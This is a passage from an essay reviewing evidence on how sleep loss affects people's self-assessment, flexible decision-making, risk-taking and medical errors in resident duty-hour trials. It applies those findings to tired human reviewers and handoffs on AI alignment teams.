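People can ask for help or put off a decision if they know they are impaired, but how sleepy they feel is a poor guide to how impaired they are. During two weeks of short nights in Van Dongen and colleagues' experiment, participants' sleepiness ratings rose only slightly after the first few nights, while their lapses of attention kept increasing. Those who had four hours in bed did not rate themselves significantly sleepier than those who had six.

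But feeling sleepy is different from thinking that you are doing badly. Someone who has stopped feeling sleepier might still realise that she is getting sums wrong. Boardman and colleagues' 2021 review therefore left out sleepiness ratings and covered experiments that compared how well people did with how well they thought they had done.

Baranski and colleagues ran several of these experiments, and in two they measured calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right about 80% of the time when she is 80% confident. In 1994, the researchers kept 16 men awake for 46 hours and tested them on mental addition. In 2007, they kept 64 people awake for 28 hours and tested them on addition, visual comparisons and general knowledge. Sleep loss did not harm calibration in either experiment. People were overconfident about general knowledge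 when sleep-deprived, but no more than when rested.

Sleep-deprived people did misjudge their own performance in some of Baranski's other work. In a 1997 experiment that also tested stimulants, people judged their performance on visual comparisons accurately for about 54 hours without sleep, then began to overrate it. In a 2002 experiment with only five people, sleep loss made them overrate their performance on a vigilance task and underrate their logical reasoning.

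But other studies have found that sleep loss can make people worse at judging whether they are right. Harrison and Horne (2000) kept people awake for about 35 hours and tested their memory for when things had happened. The sleepless volunteers were more confident in their wrong answers than rested ones were. Mathew and colleagues (2019) found the same in a memory task after repeated short nights. In Lust's 2013 experiment, people on short sleep were more likely to call a wrong response correct. Aidman and colleagues (2019) tested 13 men on medical decisions during 42 hours awake and found that their confidence became a weaker guide to whether they were right, though only in some sessions.

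These experiments do not show that tired people are generally overconfident. Boardman's review found that sleep loss changed how people rated themselves on 14 tasks, and on nine of them they became more cautious. They may have noticed that they were doing worse, or they may have expected to do badly after being up all night. Someone who has slept six hours a night for ten weeks has no such obvious warning. If she is like Van Dongen's volunteers, she may not feel much sleepier than she did in the first week, and so may not realize that her work is getting worse. The experiments by Mathew and Lust are consistent with this concern, but too few studies have tested short nights to settle the question, and the review found no clear difference between the results for short nights and those for sleepless nights.

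Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that people know which of their answers are wrong. Suppose a researcher normally gets 80 out of 100 judgments right, but only 60 after a sleepless night. If she lowers her confidence in every judgment from 80% to 60%, she is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which 40 are wrong. A reviewer needs to know this to decide what to recheck. According to Boardman's review, none of the experiments properly separated the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from a general tendency to feel more or less confident.

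### What a tired reviewer's "this looks fine" is worth

Nobody has measured how many faults a tired reviewer misses in an AI system, but invented figures can show how much it might matter. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 changes to a model's training have a serious flaw. A rested reviewer catches eight of them, a tired one catches six, and neither rejects a sound change. The rested reviewer then approves 92 changes, two of them flawed (about 2.2%), while the tired reviewer approves 94, four of them flawed (about 4.3%). The tired reviewer still reduces the risk that a change is flawed from 10% to 4.3%, but that is about twice the risk that remains after a rested review.

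The gap between rested and tired review grows if the team relies on two reviewers. If the two miss flaws independently, about 0.4% of the changes a rested pair approves will be flawed, compared with about 1.7% for a tired pair, roughly four times as much. The tired pair could do worse in practice, because two sleep-deprived people may skip the same tedious checks.

Tiredness matters less when a reviewer reports a problem, because a rested colleague can look at it and decide whether she is right. When she says that everything looks fine, her colleagues have nothing to look at unless she wrote down what she checked. A team that can't avoid using tired reviewers could ask for that record and have a rested person repeat the check before any irreversible decision.

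## Does sleep loss distort risk assessment and changes of mind?

People can reason well after a sleepless night and still fail to abandon a plan that has stopped working. *One night of sleep loss impairs innovative thinking and flexible decision making* (Harrison and Horne, 1999) tested this with a marketing game in which players had to keep revising their decisions as new information arrived. Ten healthy, trained and highly motivated people each played it during two 36-hour sessions, one with a night's sleep and one without.

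The game involved a lot of reading, so the researchers also gave a critical reasoning test to check that players could still take in written information. Sleep loss didn't affect their scores on that test. But after 32 to 36 hours awake, their play in the game collapsed. Although they were trying hard, they thought more rigidly, kept repeating decisions that had already failed, and struggled to grasp that the situation had changed. Their play didn't collapse when they had slept. The study had only ten players, but each played under both conditions, so differences in talent can't explain the result.

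In *The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making* (2000), a review, Harrison and Horne suggested why people who lose sleep might still reason well but fail to revise their plans. Logical tasks with fixed rules tend to interest people, so they make an extra effort that compensates for a short period of sleep loss. That effort did not compensate when decisions involved unexpected events, new ideas or changes of plan. A question on an intelligence test usually comes with a list of possible answers, and its rules don't change while the person works on it. But someone running a failing project has to notice for herself that her earlier information is out of date, and if she doesn't, extra effort may only go into the wrong plan.

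The difficulty of a task does not seem to determine whether sleep loss impairs performance on it. In *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Dissociated Components of Executive Functioning*, Tucker, Whitney and colleagues (2010) separated the components of several demanding mental tasks, and their results challenged the common view that executive functions are especially vulnerable to sleep loss. A tired alignment researcher might therefore still follow a proof or find a bug, and wrongly conclude that she is fit to decide whether the whole approach is working.

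### A rule that reverses without warning

The marketing game required many skills at once, so it could not show which of them had failed. Reversal learning tasks are much simpler. A person learns by trial and error which choices win money, and then the experimenter swaps the rules without telling her. For example, she might learn to press a button when she sees 17 or 42 and to hold back when she sees 23 or 58. After the swap, pressing for 17 loses money and pressing for 23 wins it. She has to work out from her losses alone that the rules have changed.

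Whitney, Hinson and colleagues (2015), in *Feedback Blunting*, gave a task of this kind to 26 people, 13 of whom had been awake for 62 hours. *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, a news story by Ferguson from the researchers' university, reports that rested people caught on to the swap after seeing 8 to 16 numbers, while the sleepless group had almost no success even after 40.

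The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly in response to something that matters to them. The sleepless group responded less strongly to wins and losses. The researchers called this feedback blunting, meaning that a person may register that she was wrong, but the news has less effect on what she does next. The weaker skin responses do not prove that blunting caused the failures, because a general drop in arousal could have caused both.

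The sleepless volunteers had more lapses of attention, and people can't learn from feedback they miss, but the lapses did not account for the volunteers' trouble with the reversal. Researchers later imitated lapses in rested people by hiding some of the items or some of the feedback, and no version reproduced the pattern seen after sleep loss. The sleepless group had also found the first set of rules harder than the rested group did, so the trouble might have come from never learning those rules properly. A follow-up with 19 people made the task easier to remember by using only four items at a time. It found the same inflexibility after about 30 hours awake, and incomplete learning could not fully explain it.

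Whitney, Kurinec and Hinson (2023), in *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss*, propose that sleep-deprived people have trouble linking separate pieces of information. They compare the effect to a mild, temporary form of the amnesia that follows damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. In one experiment they describe, volunteers heard words spoken by a man or a woman. Sleep-deprived volunteers were worse at remembering who had said a word, even when they recognised the word itself. In a reversal task, a sleep-deprived person might remember that she lost money but connect the loss less firmly to the choice that caused it. The theory would explain why sleep loss impairs learning from consequences but spares the ability to hold a few items in mind. It is still a proposal, and sleep loss also disrupts attention and emotional control, which this kind of amnesia usually does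 not.

People in all these experiments missed at least one night of sleep, and most of the tasks required very fast responses. Whitney's task gave people less than a second to respond, so the results may not carry over to a researcher who has a week to reconsider her plan. They are more relevant to a team that has been up all night handling an incident and finds that its first diagnosis was wrong. A short nap might not solve the problem, because *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* found that three hours' sleep restored people's speed but not their accuracy.

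### Chasing the last reward

Studies of repeated short nights are more relevant to a long crunch. In *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating*, Lim, Bennett and Drummond (2025) studied 36 healthy adults, mostly in their twenties, who followed two seven-night schedules at home in random order. They spent nine hours in bed each night on one schedule and five on the other. Wrist trackers showed that they slept about eight hours a night on the long schedule and just under five on the short one.

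After each week, the volunteers played a game in which they chose between two islands 150 times. One island paid a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. Before each new choice, there was a 10% chance that the islands would swap reward rates. Each session had about seven swaps. The volunteers knew the rules, but nobody told them when a swap occurred. A single failure on the better island means little because it fails 30% of the time, but a run of failures suggests a swap.

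Lim and colleagues compared several mathematical descriptions of how people made these choices. The best one gave each island a value, Q, which starts at 0.5 and changes after each visit:

new Q = old Q + η × (R − old Q)

R is 1 if the visit brought a reward and 0 if it did not. The learning rate, η, which is between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the value. A reward moves an island's value from 0.5 to 0.6 if the rate is 0.2, and to 0.95 if the rate is 0.9, so at the higher rate the value depends almost entirely on the latest visit. The model has separate learning rates for rewards and failures, because people may respond more strongly to good news than to bad, or the reverse. A third number, choice consistency, describes how reliably a person picks the island she values more. At the level typical of the rested volunteers, someone who valued one island 0.2 above the other would choose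 it about 78% of the time.

When rested, the volunteers had learning rates of about 0.86 for rewards and 0.84 for failures. After a week of short nights, the rate for rewards rose and the rate for failures did not clearly change. Their choices also became less consistent. Lim and colleagues describe this as chasing rewards, in which a tired person returns to whichever option was last rewarded and keeps less of the earlier results in mind. They suggest that keeping track of both islands takes effort, which people avoid when short of sleep.

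But the volunteers picked the better island just as often after short nights as after long ones. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean short sleep is harmless, because the better island often gives no reward and a seemingly wrong choice can be a sensible way to check for a swap. Their caution about the measure is fair, but it doesn't show that short sleep did harm. The change in behaviour may also have been small, because even rested volunteers responded so strongly to a single reward that the rate had little room to rise. The evidence that choices became less consistent is weak too, since the range of plausible values only just excludes no change.

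Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether sleep loss changes how people learn from good or bad news. Gerhardsson, Porada and colleagues (2020), in *Does insufficient sleep affect how you learn from reward or punishment?*, tested 32 people after two nights with four hours in bed. The volunteers learned by trial and error which of several symbols tended to win. Short sleep did not make them more likely to repeat a choice that had just won or to drop one that had just failed, and they applied what they had learned to new pairs of symbols as well as when rested. The only sign of harm to their learning rates was slower learning from negative feedback over the whole learning phase.

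Lim and colleagues argue that the two results are compatible. Learning more from success and learning less from failure both make a person give more weight to good news relative to bad, and the rules never changed in the shorter experiment, so its volunteers had less need to keep exploring. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing both results.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, also found that sleep loss weakened people's response to bad news. They kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours and had them bet on the roll of a die. The students could bet on a single number, with a one-in-six chance of winning 1,000 yuan and a five-in-six chance of losing the same amount, or on as many as four numbers for smaller stakes. A bet on one number loses 667 yuan on average, while a bet on four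 gains 33. As the night went on, the students chose the bad bets more often and became less likely to switch to a good bet after losing a bad one.

However, that second change had already appeared by three in the afternoon, eight hours into the experiment, before the students had missed a night's sleep. The experiment had no rested group for comparison, so it can't separate the effects of sleep loss from those of boredom, repetition or time of day. It is weak evidence that losing sleep makes people ignore bad results.

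### Old beliefs and new evidence

The island game tests how people learn from rewards. Much of an alignment team's work instead involves deciding how far a new test result should change its existing view of how safe a model is. Bayes' rule gives the correct answer when the probabilities are known. It multiplies the odds a person held beforehand (the prior odds) by how much more likely the new evidence is if one explanation is true than if the other is.

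One experiment used two cages of coloured balls. Cage A held four green balls and two red, and cage B held three of each. An experimenter rolled a die to choose a cage out of sight, then drew six balls from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Suppose the die gave cage A a one-in-three chance and the draws produced five greens and one red. The prior odds on A are 1 to 2, or 0.5. These draws are about 2.8 times as likely from A as from B, so the new odds are 1.4, a probability of about 58%. A volunteer who weighs the prior odds and the draws correctly should now choose A.

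Someone who gives the draws half their proper weight multiplies 0.5 by about 1.7, the square root of 2.8. This gives odds of 0.84, or a probability of 46%, so she stays with B. She saw all the balls and made no slip, but she adjusted her odds too little.

After about 23 hours awake, 24 volunteers doing this task gave the draws less weight than when rested, but they chose the right cage equally often, a little over two thirds of the time. When rested, they had given the draws more weight than Bayes' rule allows, so giving them less may have partly corrected an existing error rather than harmed their judgment.

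Lim, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep restriction alters the integration of multiple information sources in probabilistic decision-making*, ran two experiments with a similar task and included short nights. In the first, volunteers on short sleep relied less on both the new evidence and the prior odds, while a sleepless night had no significant effect. In the second, volunteers on short sleep relied less on the new evidence, especially in the morning. Reliance on new evidence fell in both experiments, but because reliance on the prior odds also fell in the first, it is too simple to say that short sleep makes people cling to old beliefs. Neither experiment found that accuracy fell.

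Dickinson, Drummond and Dyche (2016), in *Voluntary sleep choice and its effects on Bayesian decisions*, found a similar pattern in everyday life. They tracked the sleep of university students and military cadets for a week and included 99 of them in the final analysis. Those who slept under six hours a night gave new evidence less weight, relative to the prior odds, than those who slept over seven. The difference appeared only when the choice was hard. Because participants chose their own hours, other differences between the groups could explain the result.

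These results may be compatible with those of the island game, in which tired people reacted more strongly to the latest reward, because the tasks differ. On the islands, the evidence is itself a payoff, and following it takes no calculation. In the cage task, volunteers have to combine two pieces of information, neither of which feels like winning or losing. If tired people avoid mental effort, they could both chase rewards and neglect evidence that takes work to interpret. *The Relationship Between Sleep Loss and Decision Making* (Lim, 2025), a thesis covering three studies, reports that people on short sleep were less likely to look for further information, even when it might have improved their judgment. That fits the same explanation, but nobody has tested directly whether reduced effort links all these findings.

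If the effect extends to alignment work, a team would react too little to test results that contradict what it already believes. This is more dangerous when the team expects a model to be safe and gets a worrying result, because underreacting to a reassuring result might delay a release but is less likely to cause a disaster. An encouraging result could cause a different problem if it feels like a reward. For example, a team whose new training method works on its first trial might stop looking for cases where it fails.

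Lim and colleagues recommend standard procedures to keep tired people's decisions consistent. An alignment team could agree in writing, while rested, on which test results would make it stop a training run. Nobody has tested whether this would offset the effects of short sleep, but it would leave the team less to decide when its members are most tired.

### Do tired people take bigger risks?

Much of the early evidence on whether sleep loss makes people reckless comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from several decks. Some decks offer large wins but larger losses, while others offer smaller wins but come out ahead in the long run. Killgore and colleagues (2006), in *Impaired decision making following 49 h of sleep deprivation*, gave the task to 34 people when rested and again after two nights without sleep. In experiments of this kind, rested people gradually learn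 to avoid the losing decks, while sleep-deprived people keep drawing from them.

This could equally reflect a greater appetite for risk or a failure to learn. Nobody tells the players which decks are bad, so someone who can't connect her losses to the deck that produced them will keep choosing it even if she doesn't want to take more risk. Measuring appetite for risk requires a task in which players know the odds in advance.

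Venkatraman and colleagues gave volunteers monetary gambles and scanned their brains after a night without sleep. The volunteers shifted from limiting their losses towards seeking larger gains. According to the abstract, quoted in Bownds's blog post *sleep deprivation biases economic risk* (2011), this shift came with more activity in a brain region involved in valuing rewards and less in the anterior insula, a region that responded to losses. The people whose PVT scores fell most were not the ones who shifted most, so poor attention does not seem to explain the change.

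Two other studies complicate this account. Venkatraman and colleagues found stronger brain responses to wins after sleep loss, but in a later brain-scanning study, a sleepless night dampened responses to both wins and losses, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager. The experiment on economic decisions described earlier, *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences*, found that sleep loss did not increase appetite for risk.

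Studies of short nights have produced equally mixed results. Maric and colleagues (2017) found that people took more risks after seven nights of restricted sleep. In *Sex moderates the effects of total sleep deprivation and sleep restriction* (2022), Lim, Boardman and colleagues cite this result alongside studies that found no such change. They suggest that the results differ partly because sleep loss affects men and women differently.

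To test this, researchers asked 47 young adults to choose between pairs of gambles for real money. One gamble in each pair was riskier, meaning that its possible outcomes were more widely spread. The volunteers did the task when rested and again after either 24 hours awake or four nights with four hours in bed each night. When the goal was to win money, women became more cautious after both kinds of sleep loss, and men's choices did not change. When the goal was to limit losses, men took more risks after a sleepless night but not after the four short nights, and women's choices did not change.

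Each of these comparisons rests on roughly a dozen people, because the men and women were each split between two kinds of sleep loss. Earlier studies consistently found that sleep-deprived women become more cautious, but their results for men conflict. The evidence is too thin to predict how any individual will behave, and it would be a mistake for a manager to assign decisions by sex because of it. But it does show how averaging men and women together could hide real changes in opposite directions.

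### Small samples, mild sleep loss and null results

*Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) reviewed 25 studies published since 2014, with 2,276 participants in total. Sixteen linked sleep loss to poorer decisions, and nine reported riskier ones. Six found no significant effect. In one of those six, people who slept an hour less than usual for several nights matched well-rested people on a gambling task. In another, sleeping three hours less for one night made no difference to performance on the Iowa Gambling Task.

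The review counted studies without combining their results, so it can't be used to estimate the average effect. It also defined impairment broadly. Its evidence that several short nights can do more harm than one sleepless night includes a study using the same kind of Bayesian task as Lim and colleagues' 2024 experiments, where people weighed information differently but were no less accurate.

Two experiments that told participants the odds also found little change after short nights. *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback are resistant to two nights of experimental sleep restriction*, by Sundelin and colleagues, tested 25 people after two nights of four hours in bed each. Participants chose to gamble 37% of the time, compared with 40% after normal sleep. In both conditions they gambled more often to avoid losses than to make gains, and short sleep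 did not change this familiar bias.

*Limited change in adolescent value-based risk choices following acute sleep restriction* (Lane, Capdevila and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 teenagers who had six hours in bed a night for two nights with 22 who had nine and a half. The estimated difference in how often the groups gambled was less than one percentage point. But the plausible range ran from about six points lower to eight points higher, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. The researchers suspect their task was not sensitive enough.

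These null results weaken the claim that tired people generally want more risk. They are weaker evidence about whether tired people can change their minds, because a player who can see the odds on the screen does not have to discover that anything has changed. The best-supported finding is that people who miss one or more nights of sleep adapt poorly when a situation changes without warning. Studies of small groups found large failures of this kind in both a realistic business game and simple reversal tasks, and lapses of attention do not fully explain them.

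A week of five-hour nights appears to change how people use rewards and evidence, but none of these experiments has clearly shown that it makes their decisions worse. All of them used quick, repeated choices with known rules and small stakes. Nobody has tested whether people who have slept too little for months take longer to give up a research plan that isn't working.

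## Did shorter shifts reduce medical errors?

Researchers have randomly assigned hospital doctors to longer or shorter shifts and counted what went wrong, which provides evidence from real work instead of laboratory tasks. Most of these trials studied residents, who are qualified doctors still training in a specialty and are called interns in their first year. In the United States, residents have traditionally worked some shifts of 24 hours or more.

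### Three interns or four

The first major trial took place in two adult intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2002 and 2003. On the traditional schedule, three interns shared the work of a unit, and every second shift lasted about 30 hours. On the new schedule, four interns shared the same work in shifts of up to about 16 hours. Each intern spent three weeks in each unit, on a different schedule in each, and the researchers randomly chose which schedule went with which unit.

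*Effect of Reducing Interns' Weekly Work Hours on Sleep and Attentional Failures* (Lockley, Cronin and colleagues, 2004) followed 20 of these interns. On the new schedule, their working week fell from 84.9 hours to 65.4, and their sleep rose from 6.6 hours a day to 7.4. This supports the claim that long hours cut into sleep, although the interns used only about 30% of the freed time for sleep.

The researchers also recorded the interns' eye movements at work. They counted an attentional failure whenever an intern's eyes rolled slowly while she was awake, a sign that she was drifting off. At night, these failures were more than twice as common on the traditional schedule.

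In *Effect of Reducing Interns’ Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors*, Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004) counted serious errors, meaning those that harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so. Doctors followed the interns day and night, and nurses searched patients' charts. Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day) on the traditional schedule, about 36% more than the 100.1 they made on the new one.

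Serious diagnostic errors, such as misreading a test or failing to examine a patient properly, were more than five times as common on the traditional schedule. These errors are probably the closest match in this trial to an alignment researcher misjudging a test result. But there were only 24 of them on the traditional schedule and three on the shorter one, so the true ratio could be much smaller. A 2023 review, *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education*, mistakenly gives the fivefold difference as the result for all errors.

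Other staff caught roughly half of the interns' serious errors before they reached a patient. One intern calculated that a patient had taken in only 20 millilitres more fluid in a day than they had passed. A nurse thought the patient looked overloaded with fluid and asked for another check, and a senior resident found that the true figure was 2,000 millilitres. Partly because of such checks, few errors did any harm, and the rate of preventable injuries did not differ significantly between the schedules. The trial was far too small to settle whether the schedule affected injuries, with only an 11% chance of detecting a 25% difference in those that interns caused.

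The observers knew each intern's schedule, which could have influenced what they noticed. Two doctors who did not know the schedules then classified each incident, so any bias would have had to come from the observers.

The trial also changed several things at once. Interns on the new schedule worked shorter shifts and fewer hours a week, with four interns sharing the work instead of three. Three interns working 85 hours a week provide 255 hours, and four working 65 hours provide about 260, so the hospital had replaced the hours it took away from each intern.

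Even on the traditional schedule, interns slept 6.6 hours a day on average, but very unevenly. For almost a third of their working hours, they had slept four hours or less in the previous 24, compared with 13% on the new schedule. The trial is therefore better evidence about the effects of working through the night than about the effects of sleeping six hours every night for months.

### Two large trials with death as the outcome

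The body that accredits American residency programmes began limiting residents' working hours in 2003. According to *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, the protocol for a later trial, the first rules capped the working week at 80 hours, averaged over four weeks, and shifts at 24 hours, plus four for handing over patients. In 2011 the accrediting body cut the maximum shift for interns to 16 hours. Two large trials then tested whether relaxing the shift limits would harm patients.

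The FIRST trial randomly assigned 117 surgical programmes to keep the standard rules or to waive the limits on shift length and time off between shifts. It covered 138,691 patients in 2014 and 2015. Within 30 days of surgery, 9.1% of patients in the programmes that waived the limits died or had a serious complication, compared with 9.0% in the standard programmes. Residents working without the limits were less likely to report leaving in the middle of an operation (7.0% against 13.2%) or handing off a patient with an active problem (32.0% against 46.3%). They were more likely to say that their hours harmed their personal lives.

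The iCOMPARE trial made a similar comparison in 63 internal medicine programmes in 2015 and 2016. Its main outcome was the change from the previous year in the share of patients who died within 30 days. That share fell from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones, so it fell about 0.4 percentage points less under the flexible rules. The researchers had decided in advance to count the flexible rules as no worse if they could rule out a difference of a full percentage point. The largest plausible difference was 0.93 points, so the flexible rules narrowly met that criterion.

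In *iCOMPARE, what value does it add to resident duty-hour discussions?*, Hopkins and Secrest (2019) objected that a margin of one point was far too wide. By their calculation, it would have allowed 2,646 extra deaths among the trial's patients. They also argued that the two groups of residents worked almost the same number of hours, so nobody should have expected a difference. The same 80-hour weekly limit applied to both groups, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

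The objection about hours matters more to anyone interested in sleep. According to Penn Medicine, several hundred interns in iCOMPARE wore sleep monitors for about two weeks. They averaged around seven hours of sleep a day, and those with longer shifts slept no less. The trial is therefore evidence that hospitals can rearrange a fixed amount of work without causing many more deaths. It cannot show whether losing sleep is safe, because neither group lost more sleep than the other.

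Researchers also disagree about whether to count deaths or errors. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* (2014) separates errors without consequences from definitive outcomes such as preventable harm and death. A schedule that produces more errors may not harm more patients. Hopkins and Secrest reply that deaths are a poor measure of how well residents perform, because senior doctors, pharmacists and nurses see an intern's orders before those orders can harm a patient.

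Both points are reasonable, and the better measure depends on how much checking follows a mistake. A hospital with several layers of supervision can tolerate many errors from its most junior doctors. An alignment team with only one or two people who understand a safety test has less protection, so error counts are probably the more useful guide there.

### More sleep and more errors

The Boston researchers later ran a larger trial, ROSTERS, in six American children's intensive care units. Each hospital spent eight months on its usual schedule, with frequent shifts of 24 hours or more, and eight months on a schedule with shifts of at most 16 hours. The researchers paired the hospitals and randomly assigned one in each pair to start with the shorter shifts. Each hospital had four months to get used to a schedule before data collection began. As in Boston, doctors followed the residents around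 the clock, for a total of 72,102 hours.

Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, expected the shorter shifts to reduce errors again. The residents slept more, but errors rose. The table compares the two trials and gives serious errors per 1,000 patient-days.

| | Boston, long shifts | Boston, short shifts | ROSTERS, long shifts | ROSTERS, short shifts |
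|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 84.9 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| Hours slept per week | 45.9 | 51.7 | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| Serious errors by the doctors studied | 136.0 | 100.1 | 79.0 | 97.1 |

After adjusting for differences between hospitals and periods, the researchers estimated that errors were 53% more common on short shifts. But residents made more errors on short shifts at only three of the six hospitals. At two others they made about the same number as on long ones, and at the sixth about a quarter as many.

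Tiredness is an unlikely explanation for the rise. On short shifts, residents slept less than four hours in 9% of 24-hour periods, compared with 25% on longer shifts, and they did better on alertness tests. Observer bias is also unlikely to explain it, since the researchers were hoping for the opposite result.

The most likely explanation is workload. The Boston hospital had added a fourth intern. In ROSTERS, each hospital arranged its own staffing, and residents averaged 8.8 patients on short shifts, up from 6.7 on long ones. Even a well-rested resident has less time to read each chart or question each result when she has almost a third more patients.

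The researchers tried to separate the two effects with a statistical model. It estimated how errors changed with the number of patients per resident, then compared the schedules as if that number had been the same on both. On this estimate, short shifts cut errors by 46%. But the result depended on how workload was entered into the model. When the researchers sorted workloads into four groups instead of using the exact numbers, short shifts appeared to cut errors by 26%. With three groups, short shifts appeared to increase errors by 32%.

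A result that changes direction like this can't support a firm conclusion. The researchers used one average workload for each hospital on each schedule, so the six hospitals provided only 12 values. Workload also tended to rise when shifts became shorter, so the data contained little information about the effect of shorter shifts at a constant workload. The researchers called the analysis exploratory.

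Two other sources report the adjusted result without mentioning how unstable the estimate was. A press release from Brigham and Women's Hospital, *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that shorter shifts halved errors after the adjustment. *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, a set of French recommendations from 2025 on staffing intensive care, reports that the adjustment left no difference between the schedules.

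Comparing the hospitals gives simpler evidence for the workload explanation. Errors rose at the three hospitals where residents already had the most patients and fell at the one where they had the fewest. But with only six hospitals, some other difference could explain this, such as how closely senior doctors supervised the residents.

Other staff also seem to have made more errors when residents worked short shifts. Subtracting the residents' errors from each unit's total leaves about 53 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on long shifts and about 84 on short ones. Overloaded residents may have left more work to nurses and senior doctors, or had less time to catch other people's mistakes. In the Boston trial, where the interns' workload stayed the same, the rate of errors that did not involve interns was nearly the same on both schedules.

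Later reviews have not resolved the conflict between the trials. The French guidelines cite a trial by Parshuram and colleagues that compared shifts of 12, 16 and 24 hours in intensive care and found no difference in patient harm or residents' well-being. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, a systematic review from 2025, describes equally mixed results for doctors' alertness. One randomised trial in the review found that emergency doctors' thinking had changed after a 24-hour shift but not after a 14-hour night shift. Another found no difference in fatigue between paediatric residents on longer and shorter shifts.

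### What gets lost in a handoff

With shorter shifts, doctors have to hand over their patients sooner. A handoff transfers both information and responsibility, and the evening handoff is especially risky. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* explains that the night doctor looks after more patients, does not know most of them, and has less help from senior colleagues.

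The Boston trial had this problem even though the researchers had scheduled an hour's overlap every evening and designed a standard form for passing on information. The interns never fully adopted the form. Some teams handed over well every evening, but in others the night intern often didn't know important details about patients who had arrived during the day, and sometimes described those patients poorly on the morning round. Many staff thought communication had got worse, yet the interns made fewer serious errors.

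Handoffs probably don't explain the ROSTERS result either. They became more frequent at all six hospitals, including the one where errors fell sharply.

Some articles give handoffs an implausibly large share of the blame for medical errors. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs* attributes 80% of serious medical errors to ineffective handoffs. *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* gives a figure of nearly 67%, but only for communication errors. Both figures come from other sources. If handoffs caused 80% of serious errors, errors would probably not have fallen in Boston when handoffs became more common.

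Better handoffs may still prevent many mistakes. The best-known method is I-PASS, which has five parts. The person leaving says how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what remains to be done, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The person taking over then repeats the main points in her own words, so that either of them can notice a misunderstanding.

*Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* reports that Starmer and colleagues introduced the method in nine residency programmes in the United States and Canada. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries by 30%. These figures compare the same programmes before and after the change, so other improvements at the time could account for part of the fall. The programmes adopted I-PASS together with training, and the list of five headings might achieve less without it.

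People also have to keep using the method. *Addition of CORES* cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues examined 705 handoffs in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (2022) and found that most of the improvement lasted 18 months. But patients were no less likely to return to hospital, so better handoffs did not clearly lead to better health.

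Most of this evidence comes from trainees. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* notes that it is less clear whether the method will last among more experienced doctors, who may resent a script. Senior researchers might resent one too. Still, an alignment team could easily adapt the five parts. A researcher going to bed during an incident could tell a colleague how serious it is, what the model did, which checks are still running and what result should make someone wake her. The colleague would then repeat this back. Nobody has tested I-PASS in such a team, but each handoff would take only a few minutes.

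### Long weeks and the night before surgery

The trials mostly compared shift lengths, while surveys provide more evidence about weekly hours. *Burnout and fatigue amongst internal medicine residents* describes a study that followed more than 4,800 senior residents over eight years. Those who worked more than 48 hours a week reported more medical errors, preventable injuries to patients and lapses of attention. The risk kept rising with longer hours and had doubled beyond 60 hours a week.

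These residents were not randomly assigned to longer weeks. People who work more hours also treat more patients and so have more chances to make mistakes, and the most demanding hospital posts may be riskier for other reasons. The residents also reported their own errors. The survey could understate the harm if tired people notice fewer of their mistakes, as one experiment on short nights suggests, or overstate it if people who feel exhausted are quicker to remember or admit mistakes.

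*Multivariate analysis of the impact of sleep and working hours*, a 2023 survey of 661 residents, has the same weaknesses but includes data on sleep. Residents who slept under six hours on working days had 66% higher odds of reporting an error, even after the researchers adjusted for shift length and on-call frequency. A British study described in the 2023 review of resident work hours found fewer errors among doctors limited to 48 hours a week than among those working up to 56. But the review found the overall evidence inconclusive on whether limiting hours makes patients safer.

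*Clinical Outcomes of Daytime Versus Nighttime Laparoscopic Appendectomy in Children*, however, cites several studies in which patients did about equally well whether or not their surgeon had operated the night before. It also describes the evidence on fatigue and surgical results as sharply conflicting.

The patients may have done no worse for several reasons, none of which implies that a sleepless night is harmless. A surgeon who has had a terrible night may postpone an operation or ask a colleague to do it, so the operations that go ahead would be those where the surgeon felt able to work. Some surgeons who were on call may also have slept for much of the night. Experience could help too, because a surgeon who has performed an operation hundreds of times has less to work out during it. The anaesthetist and nurses may also notice her mistakes.

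The kind of work also matters. The appendectomy paper reports that sleep-deprived surgeons easily managed tasks with low mental demands but had more trouble with demanding ones. In one of the studies it cites, however, surgeons on night shifts completed tasks and learned new skills as well as usual. An alignment researcher repeating a familiar test may be like a surgeon doing a routine operation. Interpreting an unexpected result is less like routine surgery, so the reassuring studies of surgeons are weaker evidence about it.

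### Fewer hours need less work or more people

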